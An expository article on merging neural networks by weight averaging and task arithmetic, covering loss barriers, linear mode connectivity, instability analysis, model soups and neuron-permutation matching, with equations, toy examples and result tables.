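# When Neural Networks Can Be Combined in Weight Space: Linear Mode Connectivity, Permutation Symmetry and Weight Disentanglement

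## Combining networks by averaging or adding their weights

Model merging combines several trained neural networks into one by doing arithmetic on their weights, the adjustable numbers inside them. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights of two networks. Another takes the change that training on some task made to a network's weights and adds it to a different copy of the network. Neither method needs the original training data, and both can often run on an ordinary computer, which partly explains why merging is popular. According to Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, merged models make up roughly 30% of the entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face.

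Averaging or adding the weights of good networks sometimes produces a working network and sometimes a useless one. Researchers have offered three explanations for why the results differ, all of which draw on the same few ideas.

### Weights, layers and training

A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of an image, into an output by passing it through a sequence of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix, adds a constant to each result and puts every result through a fixed nonlinear function. In symbols,

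$$z_{\ell+1} = \phi\left(W^{(\ell)} z_\ell + b_\ell\right),$$

where $z_\ell$ is the list that enters layer $\ell$, $W^{(\ell)}$ is the matrix, $b_\ell$ holds the constants and $\phi$ is the nonlinear function. Each entry of $z_{\ell+1}$ is the activation of one neuron. Neurons that lie between the input and the output are hidden neurons, and a layer's width is the number of neurons in it.

The weights, written $\theta$, are all the entries of the network's matrices and constants. The smallest network that Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) studied in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* has 266,000 weights, and the largest base model that *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists as common in merging research has 405 billion. A full setting of the weights is a single point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight.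 Merging means picking a new point in this space using points that training has already found.

The loss $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ measures how badly the network with weights $\theta$ does on some set of data; lower is better. Researchers sometimes use the error rate, the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, in its place. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to lower the loss. It takes a small random batch of training examples, works out in which direction the loss on that batch falls fastest, moves the weights a short step that way, and repeats:

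$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{batch}}(\theta),$$

with the learning rate $\eta$ setting the length of the step. Chance enters twice. A network that starts from scratch starts from random weights, and SGD then presents the examples in random order, often with random alterations such as crops or flips of an image. Frankle and colleagues call this second source SGD noise. Because of it, two copies of one network with identical starting weights will usually finish training at different points.

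Fine-tuning is the same procedure with a better starting point. Pretraining trains a network on a large, broad dataset, and fine-tuning continues from those weights on a narrower task. The pretrained network is called the base model, and its weights are written $\theta_0$. The same base model can be fine-tuned any number of times, using different data or only different settings, such as the learning rate and random seed.

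### Averaging weights and averaging outputs

Take two networks of the same architecture, so that every weight in one has a counterpart in the other. Linear interpolation moves in a straight line from the first to the second:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is model A, at $\alpha = 1$ model B, and at $\alpha = \tfrac12$ the plain average of the two.

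The older way to get one answer out of several networks is an ensemble, which runs them all and averages what they output. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, set the two side by side for $k$ fine-tuned models, where $f(x;\theta)$ is the output on input $x$:

$$\text{ensemble: } \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x;\theta_i) \qquad\qquad \text{merged model: } f\!\left(x;\ \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i\right)$$

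The formulas differ only in where the averaging happens, but an ensemble of ten models needs ten times the memory of a single model and ten times the computation for every input. The merged model needs only as much memory and computation as any one of the models it was made from. Both methods require the same training, since they start from the same $k$ models.

A weight average and an ensemble can give different outputs because a network's output is not linear in its weights. Each layer's weights multiply the results of the layer before, and the function $\phi$ applied between layers is nonlinear. If the output were linear in the weights, the two would always agree and the ensemble's extra compute would be wasted. A toy network without $\phi$ shows how much they can differ. It multiplies a single number $x$ by a weight $w_1$ and then by a weight $w_2$. Model A has weights $(2, 3)$ and model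 B has $(-2, -3)$. Both compute $6x$, so an ensemble of the two also computes $6x$. Their weight average is $(0, 0)$, which outputs zero for every input.

### Adding task vectors

Averaging treats its ingredients as equals. Task arithmetic, which Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced, works instead with what each fine-tuning changed. The task vector of task $t$ is the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, and one builds a new model by adding any number of these vectors back to the base:

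$$\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0, \qquad\qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t.$$

The scaling factor $\lambda$ is a single number, which Ilharco and colleagues choose by trying values on held-out data. With one task and $\lambda = 1$, the formula returns the fine-tuned model. Adding several task vectors is meant to give one model that can do all the tasks and takes no more compute to run than a single fine-tuned model. Subtracting a task vector is meant to remove a skill. The natural comparison for the combined model is now a set of separate fine-tuned models, one per task, with a person or program choosing which to use. An ensemble is no longer the natural comparison, since it makes little sense to average the answers of a traffic-sign classifier with those of a satellite-image classifier.

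The arithmetic requires all the models to have the same architecture, because otherwise the subtraction has no meaning. Ilharco and colleagues also used only models that can take on a new task without new weights, such as image classifiers that accept the class names as text. A conventional classifier gets a new output layer for each task, and the base model has no corresponding layer to subtract.

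Averaging and adding are closer than they look. For $k$ models fine-tuned from one base,

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i = \theta_0 + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\tau_i,$$

so averaging them is task arithmetic with $\lambda = 1/k$. For larger values of $\lambda$ the two come apart. With two tasks and $\lambda = 1$, the new model sits at the far corner of a parallelogram whose other corners are the base and the two fine-tuned models. That corner is not on the line between the fine-tuned models, and a measurement taken along the line therefore leaves it out.

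### Loss barriers and basins

Most research on averaging relies on measuring the loss at points along the straight line from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$. The loss barrier is how far the loss rises above a baseline based on the losses at the two endpoints. There are two standard definitions of this baseline.

Frankle and colleagues subtract the mean of the two ends:

$$B_{\text{mean}} = \sup_{\alpha}\ \mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\right],$$

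where $\sup_\alpha$ stands for the highest value along the line. They stated it for the error rate rather than the loss. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, subtract the straight line drawn between the two end losses, point by point:

$$B_{\text{line}} = \sup_{\alpha}\left\{\mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \left[(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\right]\right\}.$$

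The two versions are identical when the ends have equal loss. Entezari and colleagues prefer theirs for unequal ends because it gives a barrier of zero when the loss changes steadily from one end to the other. Definitions still vary between papers. Crisostomi keeps the mean but applies it only to models of about equal loss, while Song and Zheng subtract the larger of the two end losses, so their barrier is never higher than under the other two definitions.

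In the toy example, suppose the right answer for $x = 1$ is 6 and the loss is the squared difference from it. Both ends have a loss of 0. The point at $\alpha$ has weights $(1-2\alpha)\cdot(2,3)$ and outputs $6(1-2\alpha)^2$. At the midpoint the output falls to 0 and the loss is 36, so the barrier is 36 by any of the definitions.

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity (LMC) when the barrier between them is about zero ("mode" is an old word for a solution that training finds). Frankle and colleagues counted a rise in error of less than 2% as zero. They tested 30 evenly spaced points on each line and averaged the results over nine combinations of starting weights and training runs. Entezari and colleagues mostly tested only the midpoint, after checking that a full search would have changed the barrier by less than $10^{-4}$.

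Linear connectivity matters for averaging because the average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between their weights. Earlier work had found that curved paths of low loss connect trained solutions quite generally, but these paths need not pass through that midpoint.

A basin is a region of weight space whose trained models are linearly mode connected to one another. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, object that the literature uses the word loosely and define it formally. Under their definition, a basin must be a convex set, meaning one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. On average over the set, the loss may differ from its mean by at most some small $\epsilon$. At the set's edge, either a random nudge or a further step outward must raise the expected loss to at least $2\epsilon$ above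 that mean. The set must be convex because, if curved paths counted, nearly all solutions would share one basin. Convexity also ensures that the basin contains the average of any three of its models. That average lies inside the triangle the models form, and low loss along the triangle's sides, which is all the barrier measures, does not guarantee low loss in the middle.

### Four situations

Results on merging are easy to misread because the networks being merged can be related in different ways. Crisostomi sorts the field by what the models have in common, and three of his categories are relevant here.

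In one kind of experiment, researchers train two networks of the same architecture from scratch on the same task, usually starting from different random weights.

In another case, someone fine-tunes one base several times on the same task, perhaps to try out learning rates, and wants to use all the resulting networks instead of keeping only the best. The experiments of Frankle and colleagues are similar. They trained a network for some number of steps, copied it, and trained the two copies to the end on the same data with different SGD noise. The partly trained network serves as the base.

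Most open-source developers are drawn to the case where copies of one base model are fine-tuned on different tasks. Crisostomi's example is merging a model that writes code with one that speaks Japanese to get a model that can code in Japanese. When both models are trained on the same task, there is one loss, and the merged model should do well on it, as both originals do. When the tasks differ, each has its own loss, and the merged model has to keep both skills even though each original may be poor at the other's task.

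Finally, the models may come from different bases and have different tasks, as when someone wants to combine specialist models from two companies. Their weights can be averaged or added if the architectures match, but the models have no common starting point or task to make combining them easier. None of Crisostomi's categories covers this case.

### Three accounts and where they part

According to the shared-history account, models can be combined because they were a single network during the decisive part of training, and later randomness only moves them within one basin, so the points between them also have low loss. This account started with Frankle and colleagues, and Neyshabur and colleagues extended it to fine-tuning.

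The neuron-matching account starts from a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most separately trained networks would share a basin if one allowed for permutation symmetry. This symmetry means that a layer's hidden neurons can be reordered without changing what the network computes. If the conjecture is right, independently trained models should combine once their neurons are in corresponding order.

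In *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) attribute task arithmetic to weight disentanglement, the property that each task vector changes the model's output only on its own task's inputs. When this property holds, adding all the task vectors to the model gives the same output on each task as adding that task's vector alone.

The table pairs each situation with the account whose authors had it in view.

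| Situation | Common start | Common task | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two runs from scratch on one task | No, or only the same random weights | Yes | Neuron matching |
| Two fine-tunings of one base on one task | Yes | Yes | Shared history |
| Fine-tunings of one base on different tasks | Yes | No | Weight disentanglement |
| Models from different bases on different tasks | No | No | None |

The accounts are compatible in places. For example, Song and Zheng use neuron matching to explain why a common start helps. They argue that fine-tuning leaves each hidden neuron in the role that pretraining gave it, so the neurons of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network correspond without having to be matched. But people routinely apply each account to cases outside its own row of the table, and the disagreements are about those cases.

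- Is the order of the neurons really what puts a barrier between two models? *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tunings of one pretrained model on language tasks can fall into a small set of basins, where a simple reading of shared history would predict one, and a search for a better neuron order did not bring them together.
- Entezari and colleagues worked with image classifiers trained from scratch. Does matching also work for transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, and for large pretrained models generally?
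- Is a low barrier enough for combining different skills? The barrier is a fact about loss along a line, and weight disentanglement is a fact about which inputs a weight change affects, so a pair of models might have one without the other.
- Do task vectors add because fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the output responds to the change in a nearly linear way? Several groups had suspected as much before Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argued against it.
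- Does size help? The conjecture about neuron order applies only to networks above some unspecified width, and for task vectors there is the further matter of how many one model can hold before they start to interfere, that is, before one task's vector changes the output on another task's inputs.

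## The case that a shared training history makes models combinable

### Curved paths between independent solutions

In 2018, two groups independently found that curved paths of low loss connect networks trained from different random initial weights. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses a region of high loss, which for years had suggested that each network sits in a separate low-loss region.

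Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, joined pairs of such networks by a path with a single bend. The trained networks $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are its ends, and the bend $b$ is a third point in weight space:

$$\phi(t) = \begin{cases} (1-2t)\,\theta_A + 2t\,b & 0 \le t \le \tfrac12 \\[2pt] (2-2t)\,b + (2t-1)\,\theta_B & \tfrac12 \le t \le 1 \end{cases}$$

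They held the ends fixed and trained only the bend. At each step they picked a random point on the path, measured the loss there and adjusted $b$ to lower it. They tried this with a 164-layer residual network, which has shortcuts that carry signals past some of the layers, on the 100-class image dataset CIFAR-100. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the trained path but far higher along the straight line. Halfway between two VGG-16 networks, an older design without shortcuts, the error on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10 reached 90%, the same as random guessing. For two residual designs, the worst errors on the line were 80% and 66%.

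Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, got the same result with a method from molecular physics. The method places a series of intermediate networks on the straight line between two solutions, moves each one perpendicular to the path to reduce its loss, and adds more networks wherever the loss between neighbours is still too high. They connected ten solutions for each of several architectures. The training loss along the paths stayed essentially the same as at the endpoints, and the test error rose slightly. The solutions were different, since the sets of images that any two of the residual or densely connected networks got wrong overlapped by at most 70%. They conjectured that all the low-loss points of such a network form one connected region.

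Nearly all of this evidence came from image classifiers until Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, built low-loss paths for an image generator and for a small model that matches pictures to captions. They connected only one pair of networks of each kind, and the weights in several layers did not quite reach their targets.

Two models can be joined by a curved path of low loss and still have an average with high loss. This happens in the toy network from the previous section, which multiplies its input by $w_1$ and then by $w_2$. The weights $(1, 6)$ and $(6, 1)$ both compute $6x$, as does every point on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 6$ that joins them, and the loss is zero along the whole curve. Their average, $(3.5, 3.5)$, computes $12.25x$ and has a loss of about 39 at $x = 1$.

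Every network on the toy curve computes the same function. On a real curve, Garipov and colleagues found that an ensemble of one end and a point 40% of the way along did as well as an ensemble of the two ends, so the function does change along the way. But these curves are little help in merging two models, because the middle of the one-bend path is $b$, and finding $b$ takes training. Draxler and colleagues estimated that one of their searches took about as much computation as training the network once. The average $\tfrac12(\theta_A + \theta_B)$ requires no training, but it is a good network only if the straight line is good too.

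### Splitting a run in two

Frankle and colleagues looked for the conditions under which the straight line is good. Their method, instability analysis, goes as follows.

1. Train a network from random weights for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end on the same data, but with different SGD noise.
4. Measure the error barrier between the two finished networks.
5. If it is below 2%, call the network stable at step $k$.

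Repeating this for many values of $k$ shows how much shared training two networks need before later randomness stops mattering. At $k = 0$ the copies share only their random starting weights.

Sharing starting weights was enough only for the smallest network, a classifier of handwritten digits, which was stable from the start. For the larger networks, the error at points between the two copies' weights rose to the level of random guessing. This was about as high as for the networks of Garipov and colleagues, which had not shared starting weights.

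Stability came early in training, though how early depended on the network and the data. ResNet-20, a small residual network, became stable on CIFAR-10 after about 3% of its training. Judging by test error, Frankle and colleagues found that ResNet-50, a larger residual network, needed about 20% of its training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. In both cases, the copies did most of their training separately.

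The barrier is smaller between copies that separate late because of the state the network has reached by step $k$. The copies also have fewer steps left in which to drift apart, but this does not account for the result. When Frankle and colleagues instead gave the copies the same amount of training after the split, however late it came, the barriers barely changed.

Frankle and colleagues interpret this as two phases of training. In the first, SGD noise can still lead the network to solutions that are not connected by a straight path of low loss. In the second, the loss basin is already determined, and the noise affects only where in it the network ends up.

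Stability also tracked the success of pruning, which doesn't involve averaging. Pruning deletes most of a network's weights, and according to the lottery ticket hypothesis, a large network contains small subnetworks that could have reached its full accuracy if trained alone. Frankle and colleagues found that their pruned subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when training them with different SGD noise led to linearly connected solutions. So instability seems to reflect a real change in how training proceeds, although the experiments do not explain what causes it.

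The experiments were also limited to image classifiers, and the two copies always had the same data, task and training settings. In practice, fine-tuning changes several of these at once.

### Pretraining as the shared part

Fine-tuning one base model twice resembles instability analysis with a very late split, except that the copies train on a new task after the split. Even if the base model has settled into one basin of the pretraining loss, its copies could end up in different basins of the new task's loss. Only an experiment could show whether the result from instability analysis carries over to fine-tuning.

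Neyshabur and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on photographs, clip art, quick sketches and chest X-rays, and trained other networks on the same images from random weights. They found no barrier between two networks fine-tuned from the same base, but clear barriers between networks trained from scratch, even when both started from the same random weights. The result for shared random weights agrees with what Frankle and colleagues saw at $k = 0$.

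The fine-tuned networks also had similar activations. On the X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues compared the activations of two networks layer by layer, using a similarity score. In one of the early layers, two fine-tuned networks scored 0.82, while two trained from scratch scored below 0.01. Two fine-tuned networks also made similar mistakes, and the straight-line distance between them in weight space was smaller than between two networks trained from scratch.

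| Images | Two fine-tuned networks | Two networks from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

Fine-tuned models probably combine partly because they haven't moved far apart, but closeness doesn't look like the whole explanation. On the X-rays, the networks trained from scratch were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones.

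Neyshabur and colleagues also tried fine-tuning from earlier checkpoints, saved before the base had finished pretraining. From some checkpoint on, the fine-tuned network was as accurate as one that started from the finished base. They link that point to when the pretraining run enters its final basin, which would mean that pretraining, too, settles into a basin well before it ends.

### Averaging fine-tuned models

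The average of several fine-tuned models from one basin may even be better than any of them. Neyshabur and colleagues had suggested this could happen because points between two solutions tend to be nearer the middle of the basin, where a network might perform better on new data.

Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one base model several times with different settings, averaged the weights of the resulting models, and called the result a model soup. The soup was often better than the best single model. The simplest version averages all the models. A more careful version, the greedy soup, starts with the best model and tries adding the others in ranked order, keeping each one only if accuracy on held-out data does not fall.

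Frankle and colleagues varied only the SGD noise, but the models averaged in a soup can also differ in settings such as the learning rate. Averaging still works, which suggests that starting from the same pretrained model keeps them in the same region of weight space despite these differences. The greedy recipe is a precaution for cases where it doesn't. It doesn't measure loss barriers, but it leaves out models that lower the accuracy of the average, as a model across a barrier normally would.

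A soup needs this precaution more on some tasks than on others. Averaging worked well for image classification and less well for text classification.

### Fine-tuned models on opposite sides of a barrier

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* offers a reason for the difference. The study fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, many times on each of three text tasks. The runs on a task differed only in their random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small output layer. Based on the earlier image experiments, all the runs on a task should have ended up in one basin.

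One task was to decide whether a first sentence implies a second. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model can do quite well on ordinary test data by checking whether the two sentences use mostly the same words, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer for the last example. The researchers therefore scored every model on a separate set of sentence pairs built to defeat the shortcut. They then interpolated between the weights of the five best and five worst models on this set.

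Two good models, or two bad ones, could be connected with little or no barrier. A good model and a bad one were separated by a barrier in the loss on the ordinary test data, even though both groups perform well on that data. So the ordinary loss surface separates models by how they solve the task.

To sort all the models into basins, the study introduced a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The convexity gap is the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between two models:

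$$\mathrm{CG}(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \sup_{\beta,\,\gamma \,\in\, [0,1]} B_{\text{line}}(\theta_\beta, \theta_\gamma),$$

where $\theta_\beta$ and $\theta_\gamma$ are any two points on the line. It catches cases that the plain barrier misses. If the loss falls, rises over a bump and falls again, while always staying below the level of the ends, the barrier is zero and the convexity gap is not.

Grouping the models by this gap gave two clusters. Models in the larger cluster used sentence structure, while those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered bag of words. Cluster membership predicted a model's score on the special test set much better than the sharpness of the loss around the model did, although sharpness is often proposed as a reason some networks generalize better. On a second task, spotting duplicate questions, the models also formed clusters that differed in sensitivity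 to word order. On the third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, models outside the main cluster were extremely rare.

More training helped only some of the models that relied on shortcuts. On the duplicate-question task, models near the edge of their cluster drifted toward the larger cluster as fine-tuning went on, but those near the centre of their own moved further in and remained trapped in its basin.

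Accuracy on the ordinary test data also differed between the clusters, so they may differ in more than how they generalize. More runs might also have revealed a second basin in the image experiments. Neyshabur and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned networks, which makes it easy to miss a basin that only a small share of runs reach. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* suggests another explanation for the contrast, which is that recognizing an image may depend mostly on local textures, whereas grammar applies to a whole sentence.

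This result weakens the case for shared history but does not refute it. A common base limits fine-tuned models to a few basins, but the randomness of fine-tuning can still determine which one each model reaches. BERT is not yet stable, in Frankle and colleagues' terms, when fine-tuning on these tasks begins. Two models with the same base and nearly the same test accuracy may therefore average badly, and testing the midpoint between their weights shows whether they do. The study suggests that weight averages of text classifiers sometimes perform poorly because they can land on the barrier between two strategies.

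### Why a run stays in its region

The 2018 and 2020 results are hard to reconcile. If low-loss paths connect nearly all solutions, a network could in principle move along one during the long second phase of training and end at a very different solution, but in practice it does not. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, explain this by the curvature of the loss, or how steeply the loss rises on either side of a path.

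Imagine a valley whose floor is perfectly level but whose walls are close together in some places and far apart in others. With $y$ the position along the valley and $x$ the distance from its centre line, the loss is

$$V(x, y) = \tfrac12\, g(y)\, x^2,$$

where a large $g(y)$ means a narrow valley. On the centre line the loss is zero everywhere, so nothing pushes a noiseless traveller in either direction. SGD, however, is noisy. It keeps knocking the network off the centre line, and in a narrow stretch each knock puts it higher up the wall. If the sideways motion is fast compared with the motion along the valley, the noise averages out to a steady push toward the wider parts, as if the floor itself sloped according to

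$$V_{\text{eff}}(y) \;\propto\; T \ln g(y).$$

Here $T$ is the strength of the noise, which is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Physicists call such a force entropic. It arises because the wide parts have more room, and it vanishes when $T$ is zero.

Di Carlo and colleagues then looked for this effect in real networks. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 from different random weights and connected them using the path-finding method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss along these paths was flat or lower than at the ends. The curvature rose steeply away from the ends, both in the sharpest direction and summed over all directions.

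Next they placed a network partway along a path and ran SGD, returning the network to the path after every 15 steps. It drifted to the nearer end, even over a stretch where this meant moving to a higher loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as the theory predicts for a force that depends on noise.

Finally, they repeated Frankle and colleagues' splitting experiment, measuring curvature as well as loss along the straight line between the two trained networks. As they moved the split later in training, the loss barrier shrank quickly, but the bump in curvature persisted at later splits. They found the same pattern with a larger network on CIFAR-100.

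This adds a mechanism to the 2020 account and some structure to its basins. If two copies separate after the network becomes stable, loss can be low along the straight line between them, yet neither copy is likely to cross it because the noise keeps pushing each one back. Averaging avoids this problem by computing the midpoint directly. Di Carlo and colleagues suggest that weight averages may be good solutions that SGD would have trouble finding by itself. But if the midpoint has higher curvature than the ends, the usual explanation that averages do well because they lie in a wide, flat region needs to be reconsidered.

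The evidence has gaps. The drift experiments relied on returning the network to the path, and without this it drifted away in other directions. Many low-loss paths connect any two solutions, and the search method may favour unusual ones, although the straight lines showed a similar bump. The theory explains why a network stays in its region better than it explains how the first few percent of training determine that region.

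### Regions that depend on the optimizer

The optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, may influence that choice. Both copies in an instability analysis use the same optimizer, so the experiment cannot measure its influence. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimizer for large networks, with Muon, a newer one that evens out each update to change a weight matrix about equally in all directions.

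Both are normally run with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step by an amount that a number $\lambda$ controls. Earlier theory had shown that, if training converges, each optimizer ends at a solution of limited size but measures size differently. With AdamW no single weight can exceed $1/\lambda$. With Muon the limit applies to a matrix's largest singular value, the most by which the matrix can stretch any input:

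$$\text{AdamW: } \max_{i,j} |W_{ij}| \le \frac{1}{\lambda} \qquad\qquad \text{Muon: } \sigma_{\max}(W) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}$$

Each condition defines a region within the set of perfect solutions. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for networks with two layers of weights, each region is connected if the network is wide enough. For Muon, the network needs at least four neurons for every distinct on-off pattern a neuron can produce across the training examples. The number of patterns can grow very fast with the size and variety of the data, so the result applies to networks far wider than anyone trains.

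Whether the two regions touch depends on the data and the strength of the weight decay. In narrow networks they can be disconnected. Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example in which AdamW and Muon reach separate sets of perfect solutions, and every path between them, even a curved one, crosses a loss barrier.

Their experiments on GPT-2, an early large language model, gave less dramatic results. Models pretrained with AdamW and models pretrained with Muon had visibly different singular values, but a low-loss path still connected them, and the singular values changed smoothly along it. The pattern of singular values stayed the same along a path between models trained with the same optimizer. Straight-line interpolation crossed a substantial loss barrier.

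So the shared-history account should include the optimizer as well as the starting weights and the data. It is unclear how much the optimizer matters for merging, because the theorems allow paths of any shape while averaging needs a straight one, and the GPT-2 models had no common base. Someone who fine-tunes the same base once with AdamW and once with Muon would still have to measure the barrier between the two models to find out whether they average well.

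## The case that independently trained models combine once their neurons are matched

Two networks trained from different random weights share no training, and averaging their weights often produces a network that does no better than random guessing. According to the neuron-matching account, much of this failure comes from the order of the neurons. The two networks may have learned nearly the same neurons but stored them in different positions, so averaging weight by weight blends unrelated neurons. Researchers developed the case for this account between 2021 and 2023, almost entirely on image classifiers, and have tested and disputed it since.

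### Reordering the neurons of a layer

A permutation matrix $P$ has a single 1 in each row and each column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying a list of numbers by $P$ reorders the list, and multiplying by the transpose $P^\top$ restores the old order, so $P^\top P$ is the identity. The nonlinear function $\phi$ acts on each entry separately, so reordering before $\phi$ has the same effect as reordering after it. For one hidden layer this gives

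$$z_{\ell+1} = P^\top P\,\phi\left(W^{(\ell)} z_\ell + b_\ell\right) = P^\top \phi\left(P W^{(\ell)} z_\ell + P b_\ell\right).$$

The next layer multiplies $z_{\ell+1}$ by its own matrix, which can absorb the $P^\top$. The replacements

$$W^{(\ell)} \to P W^{(\ell)}, \qquad b_\ell \to P b_\ell, \qquad W^{(\ell+1)} \to W^{(\ell+1)} P^\top$$

therefore leave the network's output unchanged for every input. Each neuron moves to a new position and takes its incoming and outgoing weights with it.

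The neurons in a layer of size $d$ have $d!$ possible orders, and in a simple network each hidden layer can be reordered independently. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) count about $10^{3498}$ orders for a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons. Chance determines which of these equivalent weight settings a training run reaches.

A network with two hidden neurons shows what this does to averaging. Let $\mathrm{relu}(u) = \max(u, 0)$, the most common choice of $\phi$. The network

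$$\mathrm{relu}(x) + \mathrm{relu}(-x) = |x|$$

has incoming weights $(1, -1)$ and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$. Swapping its two neurons gives incoming weights $(-1, 1)$ and outgoing weights $(1, 1)$, and the function is still $|x|$. But the average of the original and the swapped copy has incoming weights $(0, 0)$, so it outputs 0 everywhere. If the right answer is $|x|$, both networks have a squared error of 0 at $x = \pm 1$ and their average has a squared error of 1. Undoing the swap before averaging restores $|x|$.

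Like reordering neurons, rescaling weights can leave a network's function unchanged. The earlier toy networks with weights $(1, 6)$ and $(6, 1)$ differ by a rescaling that multiplies one weight by six and divides the next by six. ReLU networks have this symmetry too. Entezari and colleagues set rescaling aside because SGD tends to produce weights of balanced size, whereas it is equally likely to produce any order of the neurons.

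### The conjecture

Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most SGD solutions belong to a set whose members can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of them. Write $S$ for the set and $\pi_\theta$ for the reordering chosen for the solution $\theta$. The conjecture is then that

$$B_{\text{line}}\big(\pi_{\theta_1}(\theta_1),\ \pi_{\theta_2}(\theta_2)\big) \approx 0 \qquad \text{for all } \theta_1, \theta_2 \in S,$$

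and that a solution found by SGD lies in $S$ with high probability. If so, the many separate basins that independent runs reach are reordered copies of a single one.

The conjecture covers only solutions that SGD finds. Networks have many other weight settings with low training loss, some of which researchers have reached only with artificial training procedures. Ainsworth and colleagues built by hand two perfect classifiers that no reordering of neurons connects. The conjecture also covers only networks above some unspecified width, so a barrier between two narrow networks does not count against it.

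In this form, the conjecture is that each model has one neuron order that works with every partner. This is a stronger claim than saying each pair has a suitable order, and most of the experiments have tested pairs.

### Barriers across thousands of networks

Entezari and colleagues first measured barriers without reordering neurons. They trained networks from different random weights on four image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Two of the architectures were shallow, one with a single fully connected hidden layer and one with two convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image, and each filter's output, called a channel, is treated as a neuron. The table gives the barriers on the training data.

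| Architecture | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 1,024 neurons | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Two convolutional layers, 1,024 channels | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| VGG-16 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For the shallow networks, barriers were higher on harder tasks and rose and fell with the test error. The deep networks had low test errors but very high barriers on every dataset, close to the error rate of random guessing (0.9 with ten classes and 0.99 with a hundred).

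As the shallow networks became wider, the barrier grew, peaked at about the size where the network could just fit its training data, and then shrank. On MNIST it almost vanished at large widths, even without reordering the neurons. Adding layers of 1,024 neurons raised the barrier quickly. For VGG and residual networks, it stayed near its maximum at every width and depth that Entezari and colleagues tried.

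The direct way to test the conjecture is to search for an order of the neurons that gives a low barrier. Trying every order is feasible only up to about 16 neurons in a single hidden layer, or some $2 \times 10^{13}$ networks. Entezari and colleagues used simulated annealing, a search that makes random swaps and keeps those that help, as well as some early ones that don't, to avoid getting stuck. For pairs of shallow networks on the easier datasets, this lowered the barrier, in some cases to zero. With 16 neurons on MNIST, the barrier fell from 0.47 after 10 steps to 0.055 after 50,000 and was still falling. The search helped little with deep networks or with matching five networks at once. The experiment does not show whether good orders did not exist in those cases or the search was too weak to find them.

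To get around this, Entezari and colleagues built a set of networks that satisfies the conjecture by construction. They made many copies of one trained network and randomly reordered the neurons in each. The barriers between these copies come only from neuron order, so undoing the reordering removes them. If independently trained networks differ mainly in neuron order, the barriers between them should resemble the barriers between the copies.

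Across more than 3,000 trained networks, the barriers in the two populations responded in almost the same way to width, depth and dataset. The barriers also remained similar after simulated annealing had searched for better neuron orders, and the search succeeded and failed in the same cases for both populations.

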